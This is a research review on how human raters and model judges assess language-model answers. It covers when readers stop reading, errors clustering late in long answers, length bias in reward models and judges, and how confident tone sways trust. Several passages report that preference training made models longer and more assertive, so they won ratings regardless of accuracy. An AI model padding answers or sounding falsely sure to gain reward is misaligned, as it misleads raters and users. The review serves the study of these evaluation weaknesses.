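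The just-in-time model of planning lacked a rule for when to stop looking. Bai, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior*, supply one for reading. Their simulated reader decides after each sentence whether to continue, go back or stop, and learns to understand as much as possible for the time and eye movements it uses. The researchers compared it with 39 people who read texts with a limit of 30, 60 or 90 seconds. With more time, people skipped fewer words (31 per cent instead of 39), went back more often and answered more multiple-choice questions correctly (83 per cent instead of 59). The simulated reader changed in the same directions. The experiment was designed to test the theory, but its participants were reading to understand a text and had no answers to grade.

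For choices between two things, the best-developed rule comes from Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021), in *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*. They studied people choosing between snacks. In their model, a person looks at one snack at a time, and each moment of looking gives a noisy hint of how much they would enjoy it. Each hint has a small cost, and switching to another snack costs a little more. The value of one more look is

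expected improvement in the choice − cost of this look − expected cost of later looks

The person stops looking when this is negative for every option. The first term is positive only if looking might change the choice, since more evidence for the snack the person would pick anyway doesn't improve the choice. Callaway and colleagues fitted the model to half the trials in two existing experiments and used it to predict the other half. The model captured many of the patterns, including people's tendency to look longer when they liked the snacks about equally.

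The same reasoning gives a stopping rule for a rater. The example here uses invented numbers and, to keep it simple, assumes that the rater recognises any error on sight.

1. The rater has read part of both answers and is 75 per cent sure that A is better, which is odds of three to one.
2. The rater believes that 2 per cent of A's sentences contain an error if A is the better answer, and 14 per cent if it is the worse one. The chance of an error in the next sentence is therefore 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 14 = 5 per cent.
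3. An error would divide the odds by seven and leave the rater only 30 per cent sure of A. Switching to B would then raise the chance of being right from 30 to 70 per cent.
4. The expected gain from reading the sentence is 5 per cent of those 40 percentage points, or 2 points. If a correct grade is worth two dollars to the rater, the sentence is worth four cents.
5. A sentence of 21 words takes five seconds to read. At 20 dollars an hour, that time costs 2.8 cents, so the rater reads on.

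If the sentence contains no error, the rater becomes a little surer of A, and the next sentence is worth less.

| Further sentences of A read without an error | Confidence in A | Gain in accuracy from the next sentence | Its value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 2.0 points | 4.0 cents |
| 1 | 77% | 1.6 points | 3.2 cents |
| 2 | 80% | 1.3 points | 2.5 cents |
| 3 | 82% | 0.9 points | 1.9 cents |
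| 7 | 88% | 0 | 0 |

This rater stops after two sentences, when reading a third is worth less than 2.8 cents. If a correct grade were worth four dollars, the rater would read four sentences. After seven sentences, A would stay ahead even if the next one contained an error, so no single sentence could change the verdict.

The table covers only one sentence ahead, so a rater who follows it stops somewhat too soon. Two errors might overturn a verdict that one alone could not, and the full rule of Callaway and colleagues accounts for such cases. People seem to look further ahead. When Bai and colleagues made their simulated reader heavily discount later gains, it read only the opening of a text and understood far less than people did.

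### Errors near the end

Errors are often spread unevenly through long answers, although the table assumes an even spread. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) divided long summaries into fifths and used a program to score how well the source document supported the claims in each. For one small Llama model summarising documents of about 8,000 tokens (word fragments), the score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last. Three of the four models tested showed this kind of decline, the exception being a Mistral model. Scores for summaries written by people dipped in the middle and recovered towards the end, so the decline is not simply a feature of summaries.

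Those models are small and old, but later work on other tasks points in the same direction. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) found that when a prompt asks for several facts, accuracy falls steadily from the first request to the last. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) covered more than 50 models and found them more accurate early in a long answer than later, partly because errors lead to more errors. According to the summary of that study in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026), once 15 per cent of the preceding items were wrong, only about half of the following ones were right.

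A rater who assumes that errors are spread evenly through an answer can misjudge one whose errors come late. The rater may stop before reaching them, and may also become too confident that the answer is good, because the opening has few errors whether the answer is good or bad. In the table, confidence rises from 75 to 80 per cent after two sentences without an error, because the rater assumes that a bad answer is more likely than a good one to have shown an error by then. If all the errors come in the last fifth, those two sentences are not evidence of quality, and confidence should stay at 75 per cent.

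A rater who knew that errors come late would skip some of the middle and check the end, since the last few sentences would be most worth reading and moving down a page takes almost no time. The raters in PreferRead stopped early instead. They may not have known where errors tend to be, which is likely if nobody told them when they had missed one. They may also have cared more about whether an answer addressed the question, which the opening usually shows. PreferRead's answers averaged only about 136 words, and the evidence for late errors comes mostly from longer texts, so stopping early may have done little harm there.

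In the Swiss example, answer B gives the wrong year at the start, where even a hurried rater will see it. If the same claim were in the last bullet point, many raters would probably never read it. Raters could then give different labels to two answers with the same error because of where the error was.

### How well the rule fits

The stopping rule predicts the gaps near the ends of answers, but a fixed habit of reading only the first part would produce them too. More specifically, the rule predicts that people read more when the choice is close, and PreferRead partly supports this. Raters who disagreed with each other, presumably often over close pairs, read more slowly and moved between the prompt and the answers slightly more often (2.56 times against 2.42). They were also more likely to go back and forth between the two answers. But raters re-read no more often when the two answers were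 similar in meaning. This is weak evidence against the rule, since answers can say much the same thing and still differ in quality.

Coverage is harder to reconcile with the rule. Raters who agreed had read 58 per cent of the words and raters who disagreed 57 per cent, a difference well within chance. Disagreement might go with less reading if stopping early caused many mistakes, but it would go with more reading if raters read further when a pair is close. The two effects could cancel out, so the result neither refutes nor supports the rule. De Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming does not necessarily harm label quality. Their data can't establish this, because raters who all stop before a late error will agree and may all be wrong.

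The rule also doesn't readily explain why raters skipped more of the answer they rejected. With two options, the model of Callaway and colleagues doesn't predict more attention to the one that is ahead, because finding a fault in the favourite and finding a merit in its rival are equally good ways to correct a mistake. Perhaps text differs from snacks because one absurd sentence can be enough to reject an answer, while no single sentence proves that an answer is good, so a rater can safely stop reading a bad answer sooner. Or the raters may have already made up their minds and were looking at the answer they liked.

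Research on images provides good evidence for this second possibility. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 30 people as they made 1,800 choices between AI-generated images. People divided their gaze evenly until about a second before they answered, then turned to the image they were about to choose. The last image they looked at predicted their choice 76 per cent of the time, while the first had no predictive value. A rater who returns to the chosen answer last, as most re-readers in PreferRead did, may likewise be confirming a decision. This could also explain some of the nine points that behaviour added in IFLLM, since Chang and colleagues suggest that people tend to finish reading an answer they like.

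Attention can also influence preference. In the snack model, people initially expect too little of each snack, so looking at one tends to raise their opinion of it. Both effects can operate at once, and gaze recordings cannot separate them. An experimenter would have to control which answer people look at, for example by uncovering one for longer than the other, and check whether people choose that one more often.

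### Looking is not weighing

Even a complete record of what a rater read would not show which features decided the verdict. Models like the one by Callaway and colleagues assume that people are thinking about whatever they are looking at. That is reasonable for a snack, which people look at as a whole, but a rater can see an answer's length and layout before reading a word. Even in PreferRead, the blur hid the words but not the amount of text, so raters could compare the answers' lengths without moving the mouse. A rater who decided by length alone and then read a few lines as a formality would leave a record of words that played no part in the decision.

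People also read things without taking them into account. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), experts judged answers to scholarly questions. The citations often contained made-up details, which the experts rarely caught, and then only by chance, as when one noticed a mistake in their own name. Once the researchers gave them a list of possible errors to look for, invented material was among the problems they identified most often. The experts had read the citations from the start, but their construals at first left out whether the citations were real.

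In simpler choices too, how much someone looks at a piece of information can differ from how much weight they give it. In *Multiattribute Decision-making in Macaques Relies on Direct Attribute Comparisons*, two monkeys chose between drinks that differed in sweetness and in how likely they were to arrive, with a separate bar showing each attribute. One monkey preferred to look at the sweetness bars and the other at the probability bars, but both used both kinds of information to choose.

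Planting errors in known places would help to separate these cases, but none of the three studies of language model answers did this. An experimenter could put the same false claim in the first sentence of an answer for some raters and in the last sentence for others, and record whether they read it. Raters who chose the answer without reaching the claim would have stopped too soon. Those who read it and chose the answer anyway either did not recognise it as false or gave it too little weight. Asking them afterwards whether the claim was true could show which.

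## Length as a sign of quality

Researchers have measured length better than any other cue because a program can count words and an experimenter can change the count. The best-known early studies examine reward models and model judges, and later ones examine people. None of the researchers set out to test a resource-rational theory, though several deliberately varied text length.

### How much of the reward was length

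In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of a language model's gains from training came from longer answers. They trained small Llama models against reward models built from three sets of preference labels. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, the labels came from users' upvotes on answers to technical questions. In RLCD, a language model wrote one answer when prompted to be helpful and another when prompted to be unhelpful, and the first was labeled as better. Training lengthened the answers on all three sets, and on WebGPT the average rose from 100 tokens to 230.

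The researchers separated the effect of length from other changes by sorting answers into bands 20 tokens wide and comparing the rewards within each band before and after training. A model that has learned to write better should receive a higher reward for a 100-token answer than it did before. On WebGPT, gains within bands made up only 2 per cent of the total gain in reward. That figure is uncertain because few of the new answers were as short as the old ones, but the share was still only 15 per cent when the training was modified to keep answers shorter. The share was 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack, where answers were close to the maximum length from the start.

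Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. OpenAI models, standing in for human graders, preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the starting model's 56 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary training. Any preference these graders have for length can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer text than training for length did (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48 per cent of the time. Training for length must have changed the content too. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged padding and pushed the model towards fuller description.

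"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" traced length bias in RLHF mainly to the reward models. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.67 on RLCD and 0.55 on Stack. Yet the preference labels favoured the longer answer only 55.7 per cent of the time on WebGPT, 63.1 per cent on RLCD and 59.6 per cent on Stack.

### How much weight length deserves

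A grader with little other information should rely heavily on length. Those correlations look far too high for labels that favour length so slightly, but we need a calculation to tell whether they are.

If the longer answer is better in 60 pairs out of 100, a rater who can check only length should move from even odds to 60 to 40 in favor of the longer answer. In log odds, that is a shift of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, which is the weight the rater should give length. At the rates in the three sets of labels, the weight would be 0.23 for WebGPT, 0.39 for Stack and 0.54 for RLCD.

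A rater who must choose with no other information does best by picking the longer answer every time, which is right in 60 pairs out of 100. Picking it only 60 per cent of the time, to match how often it is the better answer, would be right in 52. A rater who always chooses the longer answer may therefore be using length properly.

Overuse shows only when the rater knows something else. Suppose a quick skim leaves the rater 70 per cent sure that the shorter answer is better, which is −0.85 in log odds for the longer one. Adding 0.41 for length gives −0.44, so the rater should still choose the shorter answer, with 61 per cent confidence. A rater who gives length a weight of 1.2 ends up at 0.35 and chooses the longer one. (This assumes that the impression from the skim doesn't itself depend on length.)

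The right weight to give length also depends on the question. In the Swiss example, the user wants a year, and 250 words of background cannot make the year more correct. A rater who has learned from many kinds of questions that longer answers tend to win will give length too much weight on this one.

The same reasoning gives a rough standard for reward models, though Singhal and colleagues did not propose it. A reward model that predicts labels poorly should have rewards closely tied to length, because length is a large part of the little it has learned. Let w be the share of labels that favour the longer answer and a the share of labels that the reward model predicts correctly. If the gaps between two answers in length, in reward and in the graders' own opinion follow a joint normal distribution, a reward model that uses length properly will show a correlation between length and reward of

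sin(π(w − ½)) / sin(π(a − ½))

| Labels | Longer answer preferred | Labels predicted correctly | Correlation with proper use | Actual correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.49 | 0.67 |

On Stack, proper use of length explains nearly all of the correlation between length and reward. On WebGPT, length accounted for about 52 per cent of the variation in reward, when only 25 per cent would have been justified. The estimate is rough, partly because the researchers measured the correlations on newly generated answers instead of the labelled pairs. It also assumes that the labels are correct. If the raters gave length too much credit, a reward model that predicts their labels perfectly will do the same.

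One of the researchers' experiments bears on the validity prediction. They discarded labels until longer and shorter answers won equally often, which made length useless for predicting the remaining labels. The correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.13 on WebGPT and from 0.55 to −0.09 on Stack, as predicted, but only from 0.67 to 0.62 on RLCD. On WebGPT, however, the new reward model predicted only 52.6 per cent of labels correctly, so it had learned almost nothing to replace length.

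During training, the reward models gave the two answers in most pairs nearly equal scores. When they made confident predictions, they mostly scored the longer answer higher, and most of their confident mistakes came from doing so. They may overuse length because they learned to score longer answers higher from a small number of easy pairs and then applied that rule to the rest.

### Subtracting length from the score

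Model judges also tended to prefer longer answers. AlpacaEval, a widely used test of chatbots, gives a model 805 instructions and asks GPT-4 Turbo to compare each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared the baseline model's ordinary answers with those it gave when told to vary their length. It won 22.9 per cent of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3 per cent when told to give as much detail as possible.

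Their remedy is a regression, a formula fitted to past verdicts that splits each one into parts:

log odds that the model wins = model + φ × tanh(length gap ÷ typical gap) + question

The first term is the model's general advantage over the baseline, and the last allows for some questions being harder than others. The middle term is the credit for length. In it, tanh flattens out, so the first hundred extra words count for more than the next hundred, and φ measures how much length matters for that model. After fitting the formula, the program sets the length gap to zero and recalculates the win rate. For example, suppose a model is 0.4 behind the baseline on everything else but gains 0.6 from its longer answers. The judge prefers it 55 per cent of the time, but its corrected win rate is 40 per cent.

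After the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 per cent across the same prompts. The correlation between the ranking of 38 models and Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is based on human votes, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that Arena voters may favour surface features too. But if those voters had favoured length as much as GPT-4 Turbo did, the correction should have lowered the correlation. The increase therefore suggests that the model judge relied on length more than people do, though with so few models it could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

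The regression cannot distinguish answers that win because they are long from answers that win because they contain more. To demonstrate this, the researchers cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the failures to shortness and predicted good results at equal length, so the win rate rose from 3.7 to 25.9 per cent. An adjustment that makes the regression attribute failures to the model before attributing any to length reduced this to 12.2 per cent, still three times the true figure. Because of this ambiguity, the correction can penalise a model whose longer answers really are better. Xu and colleagues later proved that the same ambiguity affects comparisons in general.

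### Making the worse document longer

The models in those two studies are long out of date, but the link between length and perceived quality persists. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents for 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. The prompts asked for excellent, good or intermediate work on six points, including depth, precision and completeness, but did not mention length. In every task, the excellent documents were on average the longest and the intermediate ones the shortest, with the excellent ones typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones.

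The researchers recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience and collected 1,530 comparisons. The lawyers preferred the document of higher intended quality 66.9 per cent of the time. That document was also longer in 99.3 per cent of pairs, so the preference could reflect either quality or length. The size of the difference in length had no clear effect. The lawyers chose the document of higher intended quality 64.0 per cent of the time in pairs with the smallest differences (up to 337 words) and 65.7 per cent in pairs with the largest (above 960 words). This would fit a construal that includes which document is longer but not by how much.

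The researchers then reversed the lengths. They kept each excellent document and had the model rewrite the weaker one, aiming to make it longer than the excellent document by as many words as it had been shorter. If the excellent document had 1,500 words and the weaker one 900, the new version would have about 2,100. Twelve of the lawyers returned to make 300 comparisons. They had chosen the excellent document 70.3 per cent of the time when it was longer, and they now chose it 43.7 per cent of the time.

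Yang and colleagues interpret these figures with a simple model, in which Q is the effect of quality and L the effect of length:

before = 50 + Q + L = 70.3
after = 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving the two equations gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so length accounts for about 66 per cent of the original advantage of 20.3 points above chance. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 12 lawyers, and its 95 per cent interval is roughly 43 to 94 per cent.

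The model assumes that being longer helps the excellent document as much as being shorter hurts it, and that rewriting changed only length. The second assumption is doubtful, because a model with 2,100 words to fill may cover points that it left out at 900. If the new versions were better by enough to win over ten lawyers in every hundred, L would fall to 8.3 and length's share to 41 per cent. If padding had made them equally worse, the share would be 90 per cent. For this reason, the researchers warn against reading their estimate as a measure of bias. Good legal work often consists of attention to exceptions and detail, so length and quality may be inherently correlated.

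The lawyers' pace suggests that they didn't read everything. Their median time was 1.92 minutes per comparison, or just under six minutes for the three comparisons in a task. That is enough time to read about 1,450 words at an ordinary speed. Based on the typical ratios and differences in length, the three documents probably totalled around 4,500 words. Lawyers are used to skimming, and Yang and colleagues suggest that they may have reached their quick verdicts partly by using rules of thumb, such as favouring the longer document.

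That doesn't necessarily mean the lawyers overused length. In the original pairs, a lawyer who always chose the longer document would have matched the intended order 99.3 per cent of the time, far more often than the lawyers did. They presumably didn't know this, or that the later pairs reversed the pattern. The validity prediction is about what graders have learned, so the reversal doesn't test it.

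### Longer explanations and missed errors

In *JudgmentBench* the longer text may have been better. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) largely avoided this problem by having the answer chosen before the length was varied. A language model picked an answer to a multiple-choice or trivia question, and the researchers then prompted it to explain that answer at one of three lengths and with one of three degrees of certainty. The length of the explanation was therefore unrelated to whether the answer was right. 179 people read these explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers.

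The researchers chose multiple-choice questions so hard that people without expert knowledge do little better than guessing. Most participants were therefore in nearly the same position as the rater in the calculation, who cannot check the answer and has to judge by appearances. Someone who has found that models write more when they have more to say would reasonably be more confident in an answer with a longer explanation. That habit was useless in this experiment, but participants could not have told this from the explanation itself.

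A small experiment on spotting mistakes gave a less clear-cut result. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 professionals each judged 15 answers by GPT-5 to questions from a critical thinking test. The questions typically asked whether a statement depends on a certain assumption. Each answer gave step-by-step reasoning and a yes-or-no conclusion. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers kept the reasoning but put an error in the conclusion. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers afterwards grouped them into short, medium and long. The percentages below come from their statistical model.

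| Length | Accepted a correct answer | Accepted a wrong answer | Spotted the error (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% | 75% | 25% (13–42) |
| Medium | 81% | 46% | 54% (36–71) |
| Long | 80% | 69% | 31% (17–49) |

People accepted wrong short answers as often as correct ones. They told right from wrong only slightly better with long answers, and clearly better with medium ones. They accepted long wrong answers slightly less often than short wrong ones, so length itself didn't seem to inspire trust. This also contradicts the prediction that people catch more errors in short answers because those take less effort to check. Perhaps the short answers contained too little reasoning for people to notice that it contradicted the conclusion.

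The study is too small to support firm conclusions. With seven wrong answers in three groups, each group had only two or three, so a single difficult question could produce the whole pattern. Length was also confounded with reading time, which the researchers did not measure. As Friedman and colleagues point out, people may have missed errors in long answers because they had more to take in, spent longer reading, or grew tired.

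Other evidence suggests that length hardly matters. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate the plausibility of answers to common-sense questions on a five-point scale. For most ratings, people also saw an argument from GPT-4o for the answer, against it, or both. The arguments often changed the ratings, but their length made little difference. On one of the two sets of questions, each extra word was associated with a change of −0.0042 points for right answers and −0.0037 for wrong ones. Twenty more words would lower the figure by less than a tenth of a point, which is negligible even if it is statistically significant. The meaning of the minus sign is also unclear, because the paper describes the outcome as the size of the change in rating in one place and as the change itself in another.

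This counter-evidence is weaker than it looks, because Palta and colleagues limited each argument to two sentences, so none was much longer than another. It is also easy to judge whether a bedroom is a likely place to listen to the radio. Resource-rational models predict that people should have little use for length when checking is this easy, and more when it is as hard as in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. The two results fit that prediction, but the experiments differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test it.

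### Economy or a taste for detail

The true-preference account, on which people want the detail itself, is plausible for the lawyers, who were asked which document they preferred and whose clients pay for thoroughness. It is also plausible for many ordinary users, and Singhal and colleagues accept that a longer answer may be more informative. It explains much less of what Steyvers and colleagues found, because their participants estimated whether an answer was correct, and someone can enjoy a full explanation without thinking it makes the answer more likely to be true. There is therefore good evidence that people treat length as a sign of accuracy when they judge whether an answer is correct, but taste may account for a large part of the effect on overall preferences, which are what developers usually collect.

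Whether people use length to save effort or because of a fixed bias is still an open question. A modest change to the same experiment could help answer it. Researchers could tell half the participants that a prompt had set the length of every explanation after the model chose its answer, and let them see over a few dozen questions that long explanations accompany wrong answers as often as short ones do. If the participants had relied on length to save effort, it should lose most of its influence on their estimates. If it kept its full influence, saving effort would be a poor account of why they used it. Researchers could measure participants' taste for detail separately by asking which explanation they would rather receive.

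## Confident tone as a sign of truth

People who are sure of something usually sound sure, and listeners use this to decide how much to trust a claim. Tone is therefore likely to be a more useful cue than length. In the Swiss example, more raters might have looked up the year if answer B had said "possibly in 1959".

### The errors that crowd workers missed

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, suspected that raters take shortcuts by giving less weight to whatever takes effort to check. In their first experiment, one group of paid crowd workers marked 900 texts for ten kinds of error, and another group scored the same texts for quality. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. Refusing a reasonable request, which is easy to spot, lowered the quality score more than any other error. Factual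 errors lowered it much less. This could mean that raters ignore what is hard to check, or only that they mind a refusal more than a wrong detail.

The second experiment varied the tone. The researchers gave five models hidden instructions, called preambles. One was to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Two more were to use simple or complex language. Crowd workers marked errors in 1,500 texts, some written without a preamble. The researchers marked 300 themselves, more carefully, to estimate the true error rates.

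| Preamble | Texts in which crowd workers marked a factual error | Texts in which the researchers marked one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

If every error the crowd workers marked was real, they caught more than half of the faulty texts written in a cautious tone but only about one in eleven of those written in an authoritative tone. They marked the most errors in the cautious texts, where the researchers found the fewest. Complex language had no comparable effect on what the workers marked.

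Workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the pay left little time for it. They earned 60 pence for marking two texts, and median pay was just over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical worker spent less than three minutes on both. The professional fact-checkers mentioned earlier needed about that long for one claim.

The preambles changed the content of the models' texts as well as their tone. When the researchers asked for a sloe gin recipe under the cautious preamble, one model wrote that it didn't know and explained ordinary gin instead. Cautious texts also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors. The cautious preamble raised refusals from 3.5 to 24 per cent of texts, though the table excludes them. The researchers marked only about 60 texts per preamble themselves, and they could see each text's tone and knew what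 they expected to find. The crowd workers' figures are more reliable because they cover several times as many texts.

The later *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) has a cleaner design than *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, which rewrote whole texts. It changes only words and short phrases, such as "might" or "without doubt", in models' explanations of their reasoning, and assigns the tone at random, whether or not the explanation contains an error. The paper treats it as well established that confident wording raises trust even in wrong answers. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends this finding beyond English.

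Hosking and colleagues also examined whether training on preferences makes answers more assertive. They thought it might, because texts that sounded more assertive received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. At the same quality score, texts from Llama 2, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, were more assertive than those from Command, which Cohere had fine-tuned on preference scores without that method. But the two models differ in many other ways, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary. Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, compared more kinds of model and found that those trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback used more expressions of certainty than of uncertainty, while models without that training used more expressions of uncertainty.

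### Why confidence persuades

Trusting a confident speaker can be sensible. Thomas and McFadyen (1995) called this the confidence heuristic and showed mathematically that it lets people with common interests make good use of what each of them knows. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, illustrate it with two friends choosing between two restaurants. One friend has heard that one restaurant is much better, and the other knows nothing about either. If the friend who knows more sounds surer, it makes sense for the other to defer, even without hearing the reason.

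The heuristic depends on speakers expressing confidence in proportion to what they know, and on speaker and listener wanting the same outcome. A used-car dealer may say confidently that a car will last another five years, but a customer has good reason to be skeptical because the dealer profits from the sale.

Pulford and colleagues tested the theory on pairs of students who had to identify a suspect from nine photographs. One student had a good police likeness of the suspect and the other had a poor one, and neither could see the other's. They earned the most if they agreed on the right face. The student with the good likeness was more confident and persuaded the other in 61 per cent of trials. In an easier task with geometric shapes, the figure was 86 per cent. People who worked alone with a poor likeness picked the right face 7 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for those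 who could talk to a better-informed partner. Some of that gain came from describing facial features to each other, so the gain overstates the effect of tone alone.

People also trust confidence when it is unwarranted. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), students compared two fictional financial advisers who forecast whether stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that stated confidence roughly matched how often the forecasts were right, and the other was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and in one experiment that adviser's confidence affected how many forecasts students thought the adviser had gotten right.

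### After a confident mistake

The validity prediction is that people should stop relying on confidence once they learn that it misleads. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, tested a version of this with two witnesses to a car accident. According to the magazine *The Psychologist*, people found the confident witness more credible until they learned that both witnesses had made a mistake about something else that day, and then they found the unconfident witness more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude that people assume confidence is a valid cue until they have evidence about how well it matches accuracy.

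Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, varied how easily people could get evidence of an adviser's accuracy. In their second study, 377 people guessed the weights of strangers in five photographs and could revise each guess after hearing from a fictional adviser. The adviser claimed to be either about 95 or about 30 per cent confident, and was either right all five times or wrong all five times. Some participants learned after each photograph how accurate the adviser had been, and others did not. A third group could buy this information for one lottery ticket, and could earn at most two tickets per photograph.

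Without feedback, people moved 93 per cent of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate, but only 60 per cent towards an unsure one's. With free feedback, the figures were 72 and 63 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. People also gave the adviser who was confident and wrong the lowest credibility rating, well below the one who was unsure and wrong. When people had to pay for feedback, they again moved further towards the confident adviser's estimate (77 against 54 per cent).

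This is good evidence for both the validity and cost predictions, and the researchers designed the study to test very similar hypotheses. They expected many people to fall back on confidence when feedback became costly. But participants were judging an adviser, and the feedback came only after their final guess, so they were paying to check the adviser rather than the current answer.

People also bought less feedback about confident advisers. Of those with a confident adviser, 35 per cent bought any, compared with 53 per cent of those with an unsure one. This makes sense for someone who takes the confidence at face value, since there is little to gain from checking a claim that seems almost certain. But it makes a confident source less likely to be found out when it is wrong.

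Each participant met only one adviser, who was always sure or always unsure, so participants could learn that the adviser was unreliable but not how the adviser's confidence varied with accuracy. An experiment in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* (2011) came closer to testing whether people learn this. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, a later study of preschoolers, describes an experiment with two witnesses who were each right once and wrong once. One was confident both times, and the other only when right. When both then gave new testimony with confidence, adults believed the witness who had been confident only when right. Adults who had to do another task at the same time believed the witness who had always been confident, as did children aged five and six.

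That result fits the capacity prediction, because tracking when a source was confident and when it was right takes effort. Palmeira and Heath (2025) report a related difference between people in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*. Reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation was highly certain.

### What a rater could learn about a model

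How useful tone is to a rater depends on the model that wrote the answers. Two hypothetical models are each right 70 per cent of the time and sound sure in half of their answers.

| Model | Sure answers that are right | Hedged answers that are right | Cue validity of a sure tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Uncalibrated | 70% | 70% | 50% |

The last column covers pairs in which one answer sounds sure, the other hedges, and only one is right. The calibrated model's sure answers are right 90 per cent of the time and its hedged answers 50 per cent. If its mistakes are independent, only the sure answer is right in 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 per cent, of all pairs with one sure and one hedged answer, and only the hedged answer is right in 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent. The sure answer is therefore right in 45 of every 50 pairs in the column.

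By the same calculation as for length, a rater should give tone a weight of 2.2 in log odds when grading the calibrated model and zero when grading the uncalibrated one. A rater who uses the first weight for both will choose the uncalibrated model's confident answer even when a skim suggests that the hedged one is 80 per cent likely to be right (−1.4 + 2.2 = 0.8), and will be wrong in four out of five such pairs.

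Feedback would soon correct the habit. A rater who starts out 90 per cent sure that the new model is calibrated has odds of nine to one. A sure answer is wrong 10 per cent of the time if the model is calibrated and 30 per cent if it isn't, so each confident mistake divides the odds by three. Three such mistakes leave the rater only 25 per cent sure, although correct answers in between would slow the change. A mistake in a hedged answer slightly raises the odds, because hedged answers are wrong more often when the model is calibrated than when it isn't. The same reasoning explains why a mistake did more damage to the confident witness.

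A rater who is never told which answers were right could grade a thousand pairs and still be 90 per cent sure that a confident tone signals truth. Developers often cannot provide this feedback, because they use raters for questions that have no answer key. The pairs offer some evidence, since two confident answers that contradict each other cannot both be right. A rater who noticed and counted these contradictions could learn to trust tone less without outside help.

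There is reason to doubt that real models resemble the first row. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that the phrases models use to express uncertainty generally don't correspond to clearly different levels of confidence, which it estimated partly from how consistent a model's answers are. If "probably" and "almost certainly" go with the same internal confidence, a reader can learn little from the choice between them, though internal confidence isn't a direct measure of accuracy. The condition of common interests is doubtful too. Like the car dealer, who is rewarded for a sale, a model trained on preferences is rewarded when its answer is chosen, whether or not the answer is right.

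### Hedged answers and inherited habits

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee et al., 2024) found that model judges and people react differently to tone, which we would not expect if the models got their habits from people. The researchers used GPT-4o to add phrases such as "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure, but" to chatbots' answers to factual questions, without changing the facts. Five model judges then decided whether each answer was correct by comparing it with a reference answer.

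Adding hedges to correct answers written by GPT-4 cut the share that GPT-4o accepted from 92.7 to 73.7 per cent, and the share that a small Llama model accepted from 95.0 to 47.8 per cent. But GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more hedged answers than plain ones. Expressions of certainty also lowered acceptance, but by less than five percentage points for every judge. Nine people judged a sample of 100 answers, three people for each version. They were right about 87.3 per cent of both the plain and the confident answers, and 87.0 per cent of the hedged ones.

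*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) cites this study as showing that language models penalise expressions of uncertainty while humans do not. (Its own experiments found that cues of confidence can sway model judges even when the summaries are identical.) But the nine people also had the reference answers, so they could check quickly. The crowd workers in the study by Hosking and colleagues had to search for evidence, and tone affected them strongly. This contrast fits the prediction that raters rely more on tone when checking takes more effort, though neither study set out to test it, and the two studies used different raters and changed the tone in different ways.

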